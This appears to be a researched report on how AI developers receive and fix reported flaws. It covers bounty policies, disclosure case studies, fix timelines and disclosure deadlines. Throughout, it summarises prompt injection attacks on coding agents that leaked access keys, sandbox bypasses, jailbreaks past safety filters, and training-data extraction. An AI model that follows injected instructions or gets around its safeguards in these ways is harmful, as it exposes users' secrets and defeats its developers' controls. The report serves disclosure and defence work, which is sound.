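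Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because they explain how to report AI flaws, even if they exclude some. Another 115 are "silent" because they accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", including the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while Nubank, a bank, described its exclusion as temporary. The boundaries between profiles are a little loose, since the proactive companies and the seven refusers add up to 53, but Piao and colleagues count only 48 companies that mention AI.

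Companies that don't say whether they accept reports of AI flaws may still fix them, as Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection. Forty-nine of these companies use a reporting form run by a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and the platform has added categories for AI flaws. A researcher can therefore file an AI report through the form without knowing whether the company wants it.

Of the proactive companies, nine actively encourage reports about AI, and most of these give examples of what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list, usually without explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate form or email address and don't pay for those reports.

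The table gives the positions of some large developers in August 2025, when the survey ended.

| Developer | Treatment of AI flaws in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Actively sought reports about model safety and had extended its bounty to safeguards |
| Google | Excluded jailbreaks, but had a separate reward programme for abuse risks |
| Microsoft | Encouraged AI reports and published separate severity ratings for them |
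| Meta | Encouraged AI reports, but excluded some problems as impossible to reproduce consistently |
| OpenAI | Kept model safety issues out of its bounty and took them through an unpaid channel |
| Amazon, Apple, Nvidia | Added AI to their general policies, with no separate programme |
| Huawei | Had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws |

The dosing flaw's prospects would therefore have depended heavily on who made the chatbot. Anthropic invited reports of that general kind. OpenAI would have accepted one through its separate channel but not paid for it, because it ruled misinformation "strictly out of scope" for its bounty, on the grounds that solving such problems takes significant research. Yet Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI was the company named most often in publicly reported misinformation incidents, with 26% of the mentions, though ChatGPT's popularity may explain much of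 that.

Some of these positions will have changed since. Piao and colleagues used archived pages to trace 205 changes to what the policies said about AI. Seven companies made changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. About 38% of the changes concerned what companies would accept and 19% concerned what they would exclude, so the trend was towards wider acceptance. Anthropic's 2026 channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks fits this trend.

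Companies were slow to start accepting these reports, though. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely on social media after ChatGPT's release.

Companies that have a policy can still be slow to respond, as Weber and Peloton were. There is much less evidence of what AI companies do with reports than of what they promise to do, and the most detailed account of what they do is from 2021.

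### Two disclosures by the same researchers

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge found that hidden characters in text could mislead language tools, for instance by concealing hate speech from a filter or corrupting a translation. They then found that a similar trick worked on programming tools, where hidden formatting could make a program look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer ran something else. They reported both problems to the makers of the affected products, and *Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) compares the responses.

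This evidence is unusually useful because mostly the same people reported two closely related flaws, one in ordinary software and the other in machine-learning models. It is also old, from a time when hardly any company had a policy on AI flaws. By the end of 2022, only five companies in Piao's sample had ever mentioned such flaws.

The researchers gave the makers of programming tools 99 days' notice before publication. *Trojan Source*, the paper on the flaw, reports that all 19 organisations they contacted confirmed receipt and nine (47%) committed to releasing a patch.

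Boucher (2024) reports in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that five of the first 13 recipients used HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive reports. The platforms often replied within hours but quickly closed many of the reports as harmless. Their staff looked for well-known kinds of vulnerability and worked within scopes set by their clients, so an unfamiliar flaw was easy to dismiss. When Boucher asked for a full-time employee of the client to look at the report, the employee usually recognised it as relevant.

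Companies that handled their own reports also sometimes delayed or ignored them. The researchers then turned to people they already knew at the company, which usually restarted the process. Someone without such contacts might have given up. Reports about models may be delayed or ignored more often, since many describe flaws that don't resemble a standard vulnerability.

Eleven of the 19 recipients ran bounty programmes, and five paid a total of $11,232. Two of those five had initially refused. Commercial firms were more likely to pay than nonprofit projects (a correlation of 0.46, only just distinguishable from chance with 19 recipients), as one would expect, since volunteer projects seldom have money for bounties.

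It is much less clear whether firms were better than nonprofits at fixing the flaw. The companies GitHub, GitLab and Atlassian patched their code-hosting websites. The Rust project, which Boucher found among the most helpful, added a warning to its compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The volunteers behind GCC, another compiler, later did the same. But Oracle closed the report about Java as "Not a Bug", and the Node.js project also declined to act. Microsoft patched its code editor, but the researchers received no commitment from the team behind its programming language C#. Responses seem to have depended at least as much on the particular team as on the type of organisation.

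Part of the difficulty was that either the programming language's developers or the editor's could block the attack, so each team could leave the job to the other. Oracle argued that its Java team doesn't make tools for reviewing code. Similarly, when a start-up's app runs on another company's model, each company can blame the other's product for a flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward reports of such flaws to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

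Boucher also found that recipients paid more attention once the flaw had CVE IDs. Many of them could have issued an ID themselves, but none did. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, issued two on the day he asked. Someone reporting the dosing flaw probably couldn't get a CVE ID, because the flaw breaks no security rule.

Developers of language tools did much less. More than two years after the researchers contacted them, Boucher wrote that the developers had made virtually no changes. The exception was Google, which seemed to have protected its translation service against some but not all versions of the attack. *Talking Trojan* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022), the researchers' summary, says the flaw had broken almost all large language-processing tools.

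Boucher suggests several reasons why the companies didn't act. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than programmers are, and security and machine-learning teams can each expect the other to act. The difficulty of retraining is a weak explanation, because one defence the researchers had proposed, cleaning up the text before it reaches the model, wouldn't require it. At least in this case, priorities and unclear responsibility probably explain the inaction better than any special difficulty of repairing models.

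This is still not a fair comparison of models and software. The researchers reported the flaw in language tools to companies through personal contacts and didn't try the bounty programmes, which they assumed would reject the reports. The programming flaw had CVE IDs, help from CERT/CC and much more press coverage. Some of the gap may therefore reflect weaker pressure on the makers of language tools.

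### Reports to model developers since then

More recent cases are more encouraging, at least for the leading developers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a way to extract part of a hosted model. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the makers of all the affected products to put defences in place, and sent advance copies of the paper to other companies that might be affected. This cooperation could be expected from developers' policies, since nine of the ten that mention model extraction accept reports of it.

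*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a flaw in model safeguards, which is a harder test of whether developers accept and answer reports. OpenAI first learned of the flaw from the research team on 17 January 2025 and received a formal report six days later. It acknowledged the vulnerability and paid a bounty on 21 February, 29 days after the formal report. Anthropic confirmed that it understood the flaw, and both companies agreed to publication.

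Yet by August 2025 OpenAI's policy described model security issues as poorly suited to bounties. Unless the company had changed its rules in the meantime, it was more generous in this case than its policy suggested. The 29 days probably measure something different from the median reply time of one day that Ruohonen and colleagues found for software vendors. A vendor can send a first reply without checking anything, whereas OpenAI had accepted the flaw by the end of the 29 days. Neither company said in its statement that it had fixed the flaw.

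*Whisper Leak* (2025) is the closest recent equivalent to the 2021 disclosures, because the researchers reported one flaw to many companies. The flaw allowed an eavesdropper to learn about chatbot conversations from patterns in encrypted traffic. From June 2025, the researchers notified 28 model providers, with help from Microsoft's security team.

OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. These four companies are 14% of those notified. Other providers declined to fix it, and several hadn't responded by November despite repeated follow-ups. The flaw leaked private information, which is the kind of problem AI companies are most willing to accept reports about, and a well-known company was helping the researchers. A stranger who reports a bad answer to a small provider should therefore expect a lower chance of a reply or a fix.

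The 14% isn't directly comparable with the 47% in 2021, because it measures defences in place and the earlier figure measures commitments. The result still suggests that a developer's size and maturity matter a great deal, since the four companies that fixed the flaw are three of the best-known model developers and Microsoft, which has handled outside reports for decades.

Published cases like these may also make developers look more responsive than they are. Academics who write up a disclosure often have contacts inside the company, and someone whose report went unanswered in a support queue has less to write about. Researchers' disclosure habits are still forming, too. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) introduces coordinated disclosure to language-technology researchers as a practice from traditional cybersecurity.

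A leading developer will probably accept nearly every well-documented report of leaked data or unauthorised access. The dosing flaw is harder to predict because a company could classify it as either harmful output or hallucination. Together, those categories were in scope in 11 of 29 cases (38%), which is a reasonable starting guess for a developer with a policy on such flaws. The chance should be higher at a company that asks for safety reports, such as Anthropic, and much lower at one that has never mentioned them.

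## Whether model flaws can be fixed, and how long it takes

A developer that accepts the report about the dosing chatbot still has to decide what to change. It could retrain the model, tell the model to send dosing questions to a pharmacist, block those questions with a filter, or write a short program that checks every dose in an answer against a table of safe limits. The developer could call any of these a fix, but some take an afternoon, and some would stop the reported error while leaving most of the flaw in place. The number of days a fix took therefore means little unless we know what the developer did.

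### Five kinds of fix

An AI product is a model plus a lot of ordinary software. That software passes text to the model, runs the commands the model issues and controls which files the model can open. Developers can change either part. The times in the table are rough judgements, since companies seldom publish how long the work itself took.

| Kind of fix | Time to make | Side effects | How the flaw can return |
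|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing ordinary code | Days to weeks | Usually few | Programmers miss a second route to the same fault |
| Removing a permission | Days | The product can do less | Another permission allows the same harm |
| Changing the model's instructions | Hours | The model may become overcautious | The model sometimes ignores instructions |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Days for an existing filter, months for a new one | Some harmless requests fail, and computing costs rise | Attackers disguise their requests |
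| Retraining the model | Weeks or longer | Unrelated behaviour may change | Attackers find new methods, or a later version loses the improvement |

In August 2026, Cursor fixed a flaw in its coding tool with an ordinary code change. The tool used to look for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, in whatever folder the user had opened, which meant it could run a malicious program planted there. *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (Cursor, 2026) explains that the tool now finds Git at a checked location and rejects any copy in the open folder. Repairs like this don't depend on how the model behaves, and an engineer can check them by reading the code.

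Removing permissions from an AI tool works well if the developer removes enough of them. In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic about a prompt injection in Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes to software. A stranger's text could make the tool reveal secret access keys. Anthropic blocked one command that the attack used. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) calls this approach whack-a-mole because other commands can do the same job. He recommends allowing only the few tools a review needs. His criticism is an untested prediction, since he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

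Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University found the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks. Google added warnings to the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. That fix is quick and takes little work, but Guan pointed out to SecurityWeek that the agent still has the same tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that models don't enforce a firm boundary between their developer's instructions and a stranger's text. If so, another instruction can make an attack less likely to work but can't rule it out.

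A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks forbidden. Developers can retrain a filter much faster than the model it protects. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested filters that had learned from only a few examples of new jailbreaks. The filters substantially reduced the success of those jailbreaks and of unseen variants, with only a modest increase in the number of harmless requests refused.

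Filters also need less computing power than they used to. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a system that uses a fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline filter and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a service handling ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000, though some of those would presumably deserve it.

Filters suit flaws with a recognisable subject, such as weapons. A dangerous dose looks like a safe one, so a filter on the dosing chatbot would have to block the whole topic, and patients would lose the correct answers too. The program that checks doses against a table would do better, at least for the drugs in the table.

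Developers can address some flaws by retraining the model itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained one model to find prompt injections that worked on the agent in its Atlas browser, then trained the agent to resist them. OpenAI gave the new version to all Atlas users and also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions. The company doesn't say how long this took, and its own system found the flaws, so the case is weak evidence about how developers handle outsiders' reports. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved".

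Developers also have to choose how much of a weakness to address. Government testers in Britain, at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in the United States, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found several ways past Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company patched one set of weaknesses directly. After a more sophisticated jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards, because blocking that one input would have left the wider weakness in place.

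### When "fixed" is a percentage

Suppose an attack worked in 40 of 100 trials when someone reported it, and in 2 of 100 after the developer tried to fix it. The developer has clearly improved the model, but whether the flaw is fixed depends on what an attacker can do with the 2% of attempts that still work.

If a fix lowers an attack's success rate from 40% to 2% per try, an attacker needs 35 tries instead of two for a better than even chance of success (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%). If tries are free and take a few seconds each, the fix delays the attacker by a couple of minutes.

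The fix helps much more if failed tries can get the attacker caught. Suppose each try also has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The fix then lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed from 80%, or 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), to about 17%, or 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10). The attacker may be able to open another account, but that takes time and perhaps a new phone number.

UK AISI saw something similar when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers eventually needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user, but it had switched off its banning system so they could continue.

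A hundred trials is also a small test. If two succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. If the reporter and the developer agree that "fixed" means a success rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 trials without a success to show it with 95% confidence, or 473 trials with at most one. They should agree on the threshold before the developer starts work, because afterwards each side will be tempted to choose the figure that suits it.

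The threshold should depend on the harm. A 1% error rate may be fine for film recommendations, but a chatbot that advises on drug doses would give 1,000 dangerous answers for every 100,000 questions at that rate.

The reported input is also the easiest one to fix. A proper test includes variants of it, and harmless requests to check for side effects. These results are invented:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
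|---|---|---|
| The reported attack works | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Rewordings the developer has seen work | 38 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Rewordings the reporter kept back work | 39 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Translations into another language work | 36 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| The model refuses a harmless request | 1 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

This developer could truthfully announce that it had cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. But reworded versions of the attack still succeed about one time in six, and translated versions succeed almost as often as before the fix. The reporter was right to withhold some rewordings, because a developer that has the whole test can train the model to pass it. Someone should also repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version, as programmers do for old software bugs.

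For the dosing flaw, which involves no attacker, the variants would be other drugs, other languages and other ways of asking. The last row matters even more for this flaw, because a chatbot could avoid giving dangerous doses by refusing every question about medicines.

Claims about safeguards also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and no attack got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks. An attack that got full answers to only three questions wouldn't count as universal, but it could still be serious if one of them was the answer the attacker wanted. Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust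 defences.

### Fourteen reports to AI developers

The table lists documented reports about AI products in order of report date. A dash means the date or answer is unknown.

| Product | Reported | First reply | Fixed | Published | Vendor's advisory or CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (leak of training data) | 30 Aug 2023 | – | By 28 Nov 2023 | 28 Nov 2023 | – |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Jan 2025 | – | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 |
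| Devin | 6 Apr 2025 | A few days later | No answer by publication | Aug 2025 | – |
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | – | 6 June 2025 | Aug 2025 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | – | 12 Aug 2025 | 12 Aug 2025 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Cursor | 7 July 2025 | – | – | 1 Aug 2025 | CVE-2025-54135 |
| Cursor | 16 July 2025 | – | – | 5 Aug 2025 | CVE-2025-54136 |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | July 2025 | – | Within one business day | 12 Sept 2025 | Company blog post |
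| ChatGPT Agent (Aurascape) | 4 Aug 2025 | Same day | Within two weeks | 26 Aug 2025 | – |
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 Oct 2025 | – | 25 Nov 2025 | 15 Apr 2026 | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 Oct 2025 | – | – | 15 Apr 2026 | None |
| Cursor (Mindgard) | 15 Dec 2025 | 15 Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Company forum post |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 Feb 2026 | – | 4 Mar 2026, perhaps partly | 15 Apr 2026 | None |
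| Claude Code's sandbox | 3 Apr 2026 | – | 31 Mar 2026 | – | None |

Three of these cases come from the Month of AI Bugs, a series of 29 posts that the security blog Embrace The Red published in August 2025 (listed in its *Wrap Up*), mostly about AI agents that write code. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on the project, describes vendors' responses as ranging from rapid fixes with CVE IDs to delayed fixes or no fix.

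Anthropic was among the faster developers, fixing a flaw in its coding agent in 11 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The agent could run too many commands without asking permission, and the researcher had proposed removing four from the list. Users with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) records, so the patch gap was short.

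Microsoft took 44 days to fix the flaw in GitHub Copilot. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that Microsoft told the researcher it was already tracking the problem, so the company had known about the flaw for longer than the table suggests. Microsoft released the fix with its monthly updates, on the date that stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives for the CVE's publication.

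According to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged a flaw report within days but then left several questions about a fix unanswered. The researcher published after more than 120 days. Cognition promises in its disclosure policy to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and resolve valid ones as quickly as possible, but it sets no deadline for fixes.

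Microsoft took at least 90 days to fix a flaw in 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email, even though it runs the product centrally. Aim Security reported in January 2025 that an attacker could extract a company's data, and published the flaw on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Information Security Buzz notes that Microsoft fixed it in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The 90-day minimum assumes the report came on the last day of January and the fix on the first of May. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, thanked the finders and said it had fully mitigated the problem, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

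The two other Cursor flaws with CVE IDs became public within 25 days of being reported to the company, according to Tenable.

OpenAI's fastest fix was for a problem found by testers it had invited. In July 2025 CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses a computer for its user. By combining them with a prompt injection, the testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't say what it changed, but the attack needed both the vulnerabilities and the prompt injection, so fixing the vulnerabilities would have been enough to stop it, and programmers can often do that in a day. The quick fix is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI can stop prompt injection that quickly.

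Aurascape, a security company whose announcement mentions no such arrangement, also got a quick response. Aurascape says OpenAI confirmed its report the same day and patched the flaw within two weeks. The flaw was in the temporary virtual machine that ChatGPT gives each session, so this too looks like a product repair.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI is more informative about safeguards, though it includes no dates for individual fixes. Between May and August 2025, the institute made more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by training its filters. Unlike outside researchers who report through a web form, the institute's testers met with OpenAI's team about once a week and could see prototypes and the reasoning of the company's monitoring models.

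### Bounties without advisories

Anthropic paid Guan $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500 for the 2026 disclosures about their coding agents, but none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the companies responded to questions about this.

They gave some of their reasons in their replies to Guan. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It now tells customers in its documentation to use the tool only on changes from people they trust. That may be enough for a company that reviews only its employees' code, but it doesn't help an open-source project that is meant to take changes from strangers.

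GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it when Guan sent more evidence. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives 4 March 2026 as the date of a fix. But in the closing message Guan quotes, GitHub called the problem a known design limitation that it was still exploring ways to restrict. Google's fix date is missing. The company paid its bounty after 83 days, but that doesn't establish that users had a fix.

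The silence also affects how many users get the repair. Guan told Lyons that some users had set their systems to keep using a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that without a CVE ID, the programs companies use to scan for outdated software won't warn these users. If time to fix ends when the repair reaches users, the fix took longer than Anthropic's 39 days for them.

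Anthropic also published no advisory for a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the internet addresses the agent can reach. The company has a better defence in this case, because it said it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, and the dates support this. The fix appeared in public code on 27 March 2026 and in a release on 31 March, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*.

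Still, the flaw had existed for more than five months. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes it and another way around the sandbox, which did get a CVE ID. Ordinary code repairs can therefore leave a second route open too. Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026) records another CVE ID, assigned in June 2026 for a data leak through a website that Claude Code trusted by default. The 2025 flaw in the list of permitted commands had a similar cause.

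### An easy fix that took eight months

The slowest confirmed fix in the table was for the flaw in how Cursor looked for Git, which did not involve the model. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes how the AI security company emailed Cursor's published address for such reports on 15 December 2025. Mindgard heard nothing until January, when it asked publicly for a contact and Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to Cursor's bounty programme had failed.

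Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which closed it the next day as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw, reopened the report and passed it to Cursor. Cursor didn't answer requests for an update in February, March and April. Mindgard published the details on 14 July, 211 days after its first email. Cursor had released nearly 200 versions in that time, so it had many chances to ship a fix.

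Cursor replied that customers share responsibility for what they open. The flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder that already contained the malicious program, and they could turn on a setting called Workspace Trust to restrict unfamiliar folders. Cursor accepted that it should have told Mindgard of its decision much sooner.

Mindgard objects in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that Workspace Trust is off by default and, when on, disables the AI features in restricted folders. It also argues that a vendor may decide which flaws earn a bounty, but that this doesn't determine whether customers need a fix. Mindgard's argument is the stronger one, because other programming tools had already fixed the same flaw and developers routinely open unfamiliar folders to find out what is in them.

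Cursor released its fix in August, between 18 and 48 days after publication. The timing fits the economists' finding that publication speeds up patches, but Cursor doesn't say why it changed its mind, and a single case can't establish a cause.

Other vendors have declined to change a design at all. When Tenable reported a prompt injection in GitHub's Copilot Chat, Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. In October 2025, Ox Security warned the makers of Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, that both products contained outdated browser software. Cursor's maker called the crash Ox demonstrated out of scope, and Windsurf's maker had not replied when BeyondMachines described the case.

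When a developer refuses to fix a flaw, many other companies can be left to fix it in their own products. Researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to change a part of the Model Context Protocol, its standard for connecting models to tools, because they considered that part unsafe. Anthropic replied that it worked as intended, so each affected product needed its own fix. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) reports that these products had received ten CVE IDs for the resulting vulnerabilities by April 2026.

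### How the times compare with software's

Published cases are a biased sample. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says the project aimed partly to expose unresponsive vendors, which would make developers look slow. Other cases would make them look fast, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which of the government testers' findings to describe, and security companies like to announce a quick success with a famous customer. Reports that led to nothing are also mostly missing.

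Nine of the reports concern product flaws and have enough dates for a rough comparison. The nine exclude the sandbox flaw, which Anthropic fixed before the report, and the three cases with no fix date. Developers fixed six of the nine within 90 days, and the median time to a fix was 39 days. Of the bugs Project Zero reported, software vendors fixed 78% within 90 days, and those they fixed took an average of 61 days. Nine cases are far too few to show whether AI developers are faster or slower, but they suggest that a willing developer can fix an AI product about as quickly as vendors fix other software, as long as it can change the code or permissions around the model.

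The comparison favors AI developers in one respect, because it counts Anthropic's single blocked command and GitHub's possibly partial change as fixes. Software vendors also release incomplete fixes, but the study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that only about 7% of security fixes were incomplete. No comparable figure exists for AI products.

The 2023 leak of training data from ChatGPT is the only flaw in the table that lay mainly in a model's behaviour. Models memorise some of the text they learn from, and researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they thank OpenAI for its help in mitigating the problem. When 404 Media tried the published method, ChatGPT refused.

 

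Despite that refusal, a writer for The Decoder could still reproduce the leak in a version of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft offered through its own cloud service. A developer's update may not reach copies of the model that another company sells from its own servers.

OpenAI stopped the method reported in 2023 within the 90 days that software researchers usually allow for a fix, but blocking one method doesn't remove the text a model has memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks, the 2023 method and a second one, that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples.

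For flaws like this, developers should publish the date when the reported input fell below the agreed threshold and the date when a variant next rose above it. With enough cases, researchers could use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long such fixes last.

The dosing chatbot's developer could probably meet a 90-day deadline, perhaps within days, by having the chatbot refuse dosing questions in the affected language. Bringing dangerous errors below 1% while still answering those questions would take much more work. The developer would need clinicians fluent in the language to write and check examples, and probably a new version of the model. None of the published cases shows how long that kind of repair takes.

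## How long a flaw should stay secret now that AI finds flaws

Anyone who reports the dosing flaw with a deadline has to set it without knowing how long the repair will take. Software researchers commonly allow 90 days, but in November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic, which both report many bugs in other organisations' software, announced within three days of each other that 90 days had become too long. They were responding to AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and their reasons apply much better to some model flaws than to others.

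### Two assumptions behind 90 days

An embargo, the period when a report stays secret, protects users only if attackers don't find the bug in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the old norms assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon and that people needed time to write fixes. Anthropic thinks AI has weakened both assumptions. If one model can find a bug, someone using another model increasingly can too, and models can also help write the fix.

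People who run open-source projects have seen separate groups find the same flaws. In April 2026, Stanley (2026) asked other open-source developers in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether there was any point in keeping AI-found bugs secret. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same bugs during the embargo. Later that year, a team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and the security company Wiz found it independently.

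Stanley also listed reasons for doubt. AI searches were still slow and expensive, so Stanley thought calling such bugs easy to find was like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any bug. The evidence also comes from people who report what they find. Attackers don't, so nobody knows how often they find the same bugs.

That unknown rate largely determines whether a shorter deadline helps. Suppose vendors given 90 days would fix a bug on day 60. If the reporter allows only 30 days, some will fix it by day 30, but others will still take 60, and the details will be public for the 30 days before their users get a fix. The table shows, for invented discovery rates, how many days the bug is both unfixed and known to an attacker.

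| Daily chance that an attacker finds the bug | Secret, fixed on day 60 | Secret, fixed on day 30 | Published on day 30, fixed on day 60 | Share of vendors that must speed up for the short deadline to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 days | 0.5 days | 30.5 days | 96% |
| 1% | 15.2 days | 4.2 days | 34.2 days | 64% |

When attackers seldom find the bug themselves, the short deadline helps only if nearly every vendor meets it. If attackers find the bug ten times as often, about two-thirds of vendors need to meet the deadline for it to help. The example assumes that one attacker finding the bug is as bad as publishing it to everyone. Publication is usually worse, so the share of vendors needed would be higher in both cases.

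AI has weakened the second assumption less. For the browser bugs that Schoen studied, writing the fix took about 9 of the 46 days, and getting it to users took the rest. A model that writes a patch in an hour doesn't remove the delay in delivering it. Such a model helps most where the same organisation owns the code and can accept the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that companies used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to the fact that they were patching their own code.

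AI also makes it more dangerous to wait after a fix comes out. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a bug, such as a patch, into a working exploit. Project Zero now assumes that attackers may need almost no time to turn a patch into an attack. If so, keeping the written details secret for another 30 days gives users little protection.

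### Project Zero's fixed date

Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published each bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped its 14-day grace period. The team may publish early if the details are already public or the vendor asks it to. Bugs that attackers are using fall under a separate Google policy. The team also expects to make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

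Until February, the new rule gives some vendors more time than the old policy did. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 40, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 70. With a 60-day limit, the same vendor's users will have 20 days to install the update before the details come out, and with a 30-day limit the details will come out ten days before the fix.

Besides faster attacks, Silvanovich gives a practical reason for the change. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one. It often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a bug was fixed. The team will still track fixes, but its decision to publish will no longer depend on them.

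Vendors raised three objections before the change. They said that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also said that companies might put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more severe ones that had no deadline, and that a company that couldn't meet the new deadline might stop trying. The last objection fits the economists' model of vendor delay, in which a tighter deadline didn't hurry the vendor with the least to lose.

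Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts, which deals reasonably well with the first objection but does much less about the second. A 30-day deadline will also be hard to meet. In Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021, Google took an average of 44 days to fix a flaw and Microsoft took 83.

### Anthropic's shorter limits and its overdue reports

Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 for others, starting with reports it makes on 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It keeps a seven-day limit for bugs that attackers are already using.

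Anthropic's policy is more flexible than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. The new limits don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. But *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also commits Anthropic to sharing details once the limit expires or a patch arrives, whichever comes first. This probably means that a summary comes first and the technical details follow, though the policy could be clearer.

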